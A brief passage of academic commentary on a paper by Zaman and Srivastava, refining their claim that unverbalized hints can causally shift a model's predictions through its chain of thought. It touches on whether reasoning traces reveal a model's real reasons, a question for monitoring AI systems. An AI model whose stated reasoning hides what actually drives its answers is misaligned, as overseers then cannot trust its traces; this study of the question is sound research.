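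Zaman and Srivastava write in their abstract that "even non-verbalized hints can causally mediate prediction changes through the CoT". Strictly, the trace mediates the hint's effect. With that correction, this is a dependence claim, and their experiments with swapped traces support it. They do not claim here that the trace gives the model's real reasons.
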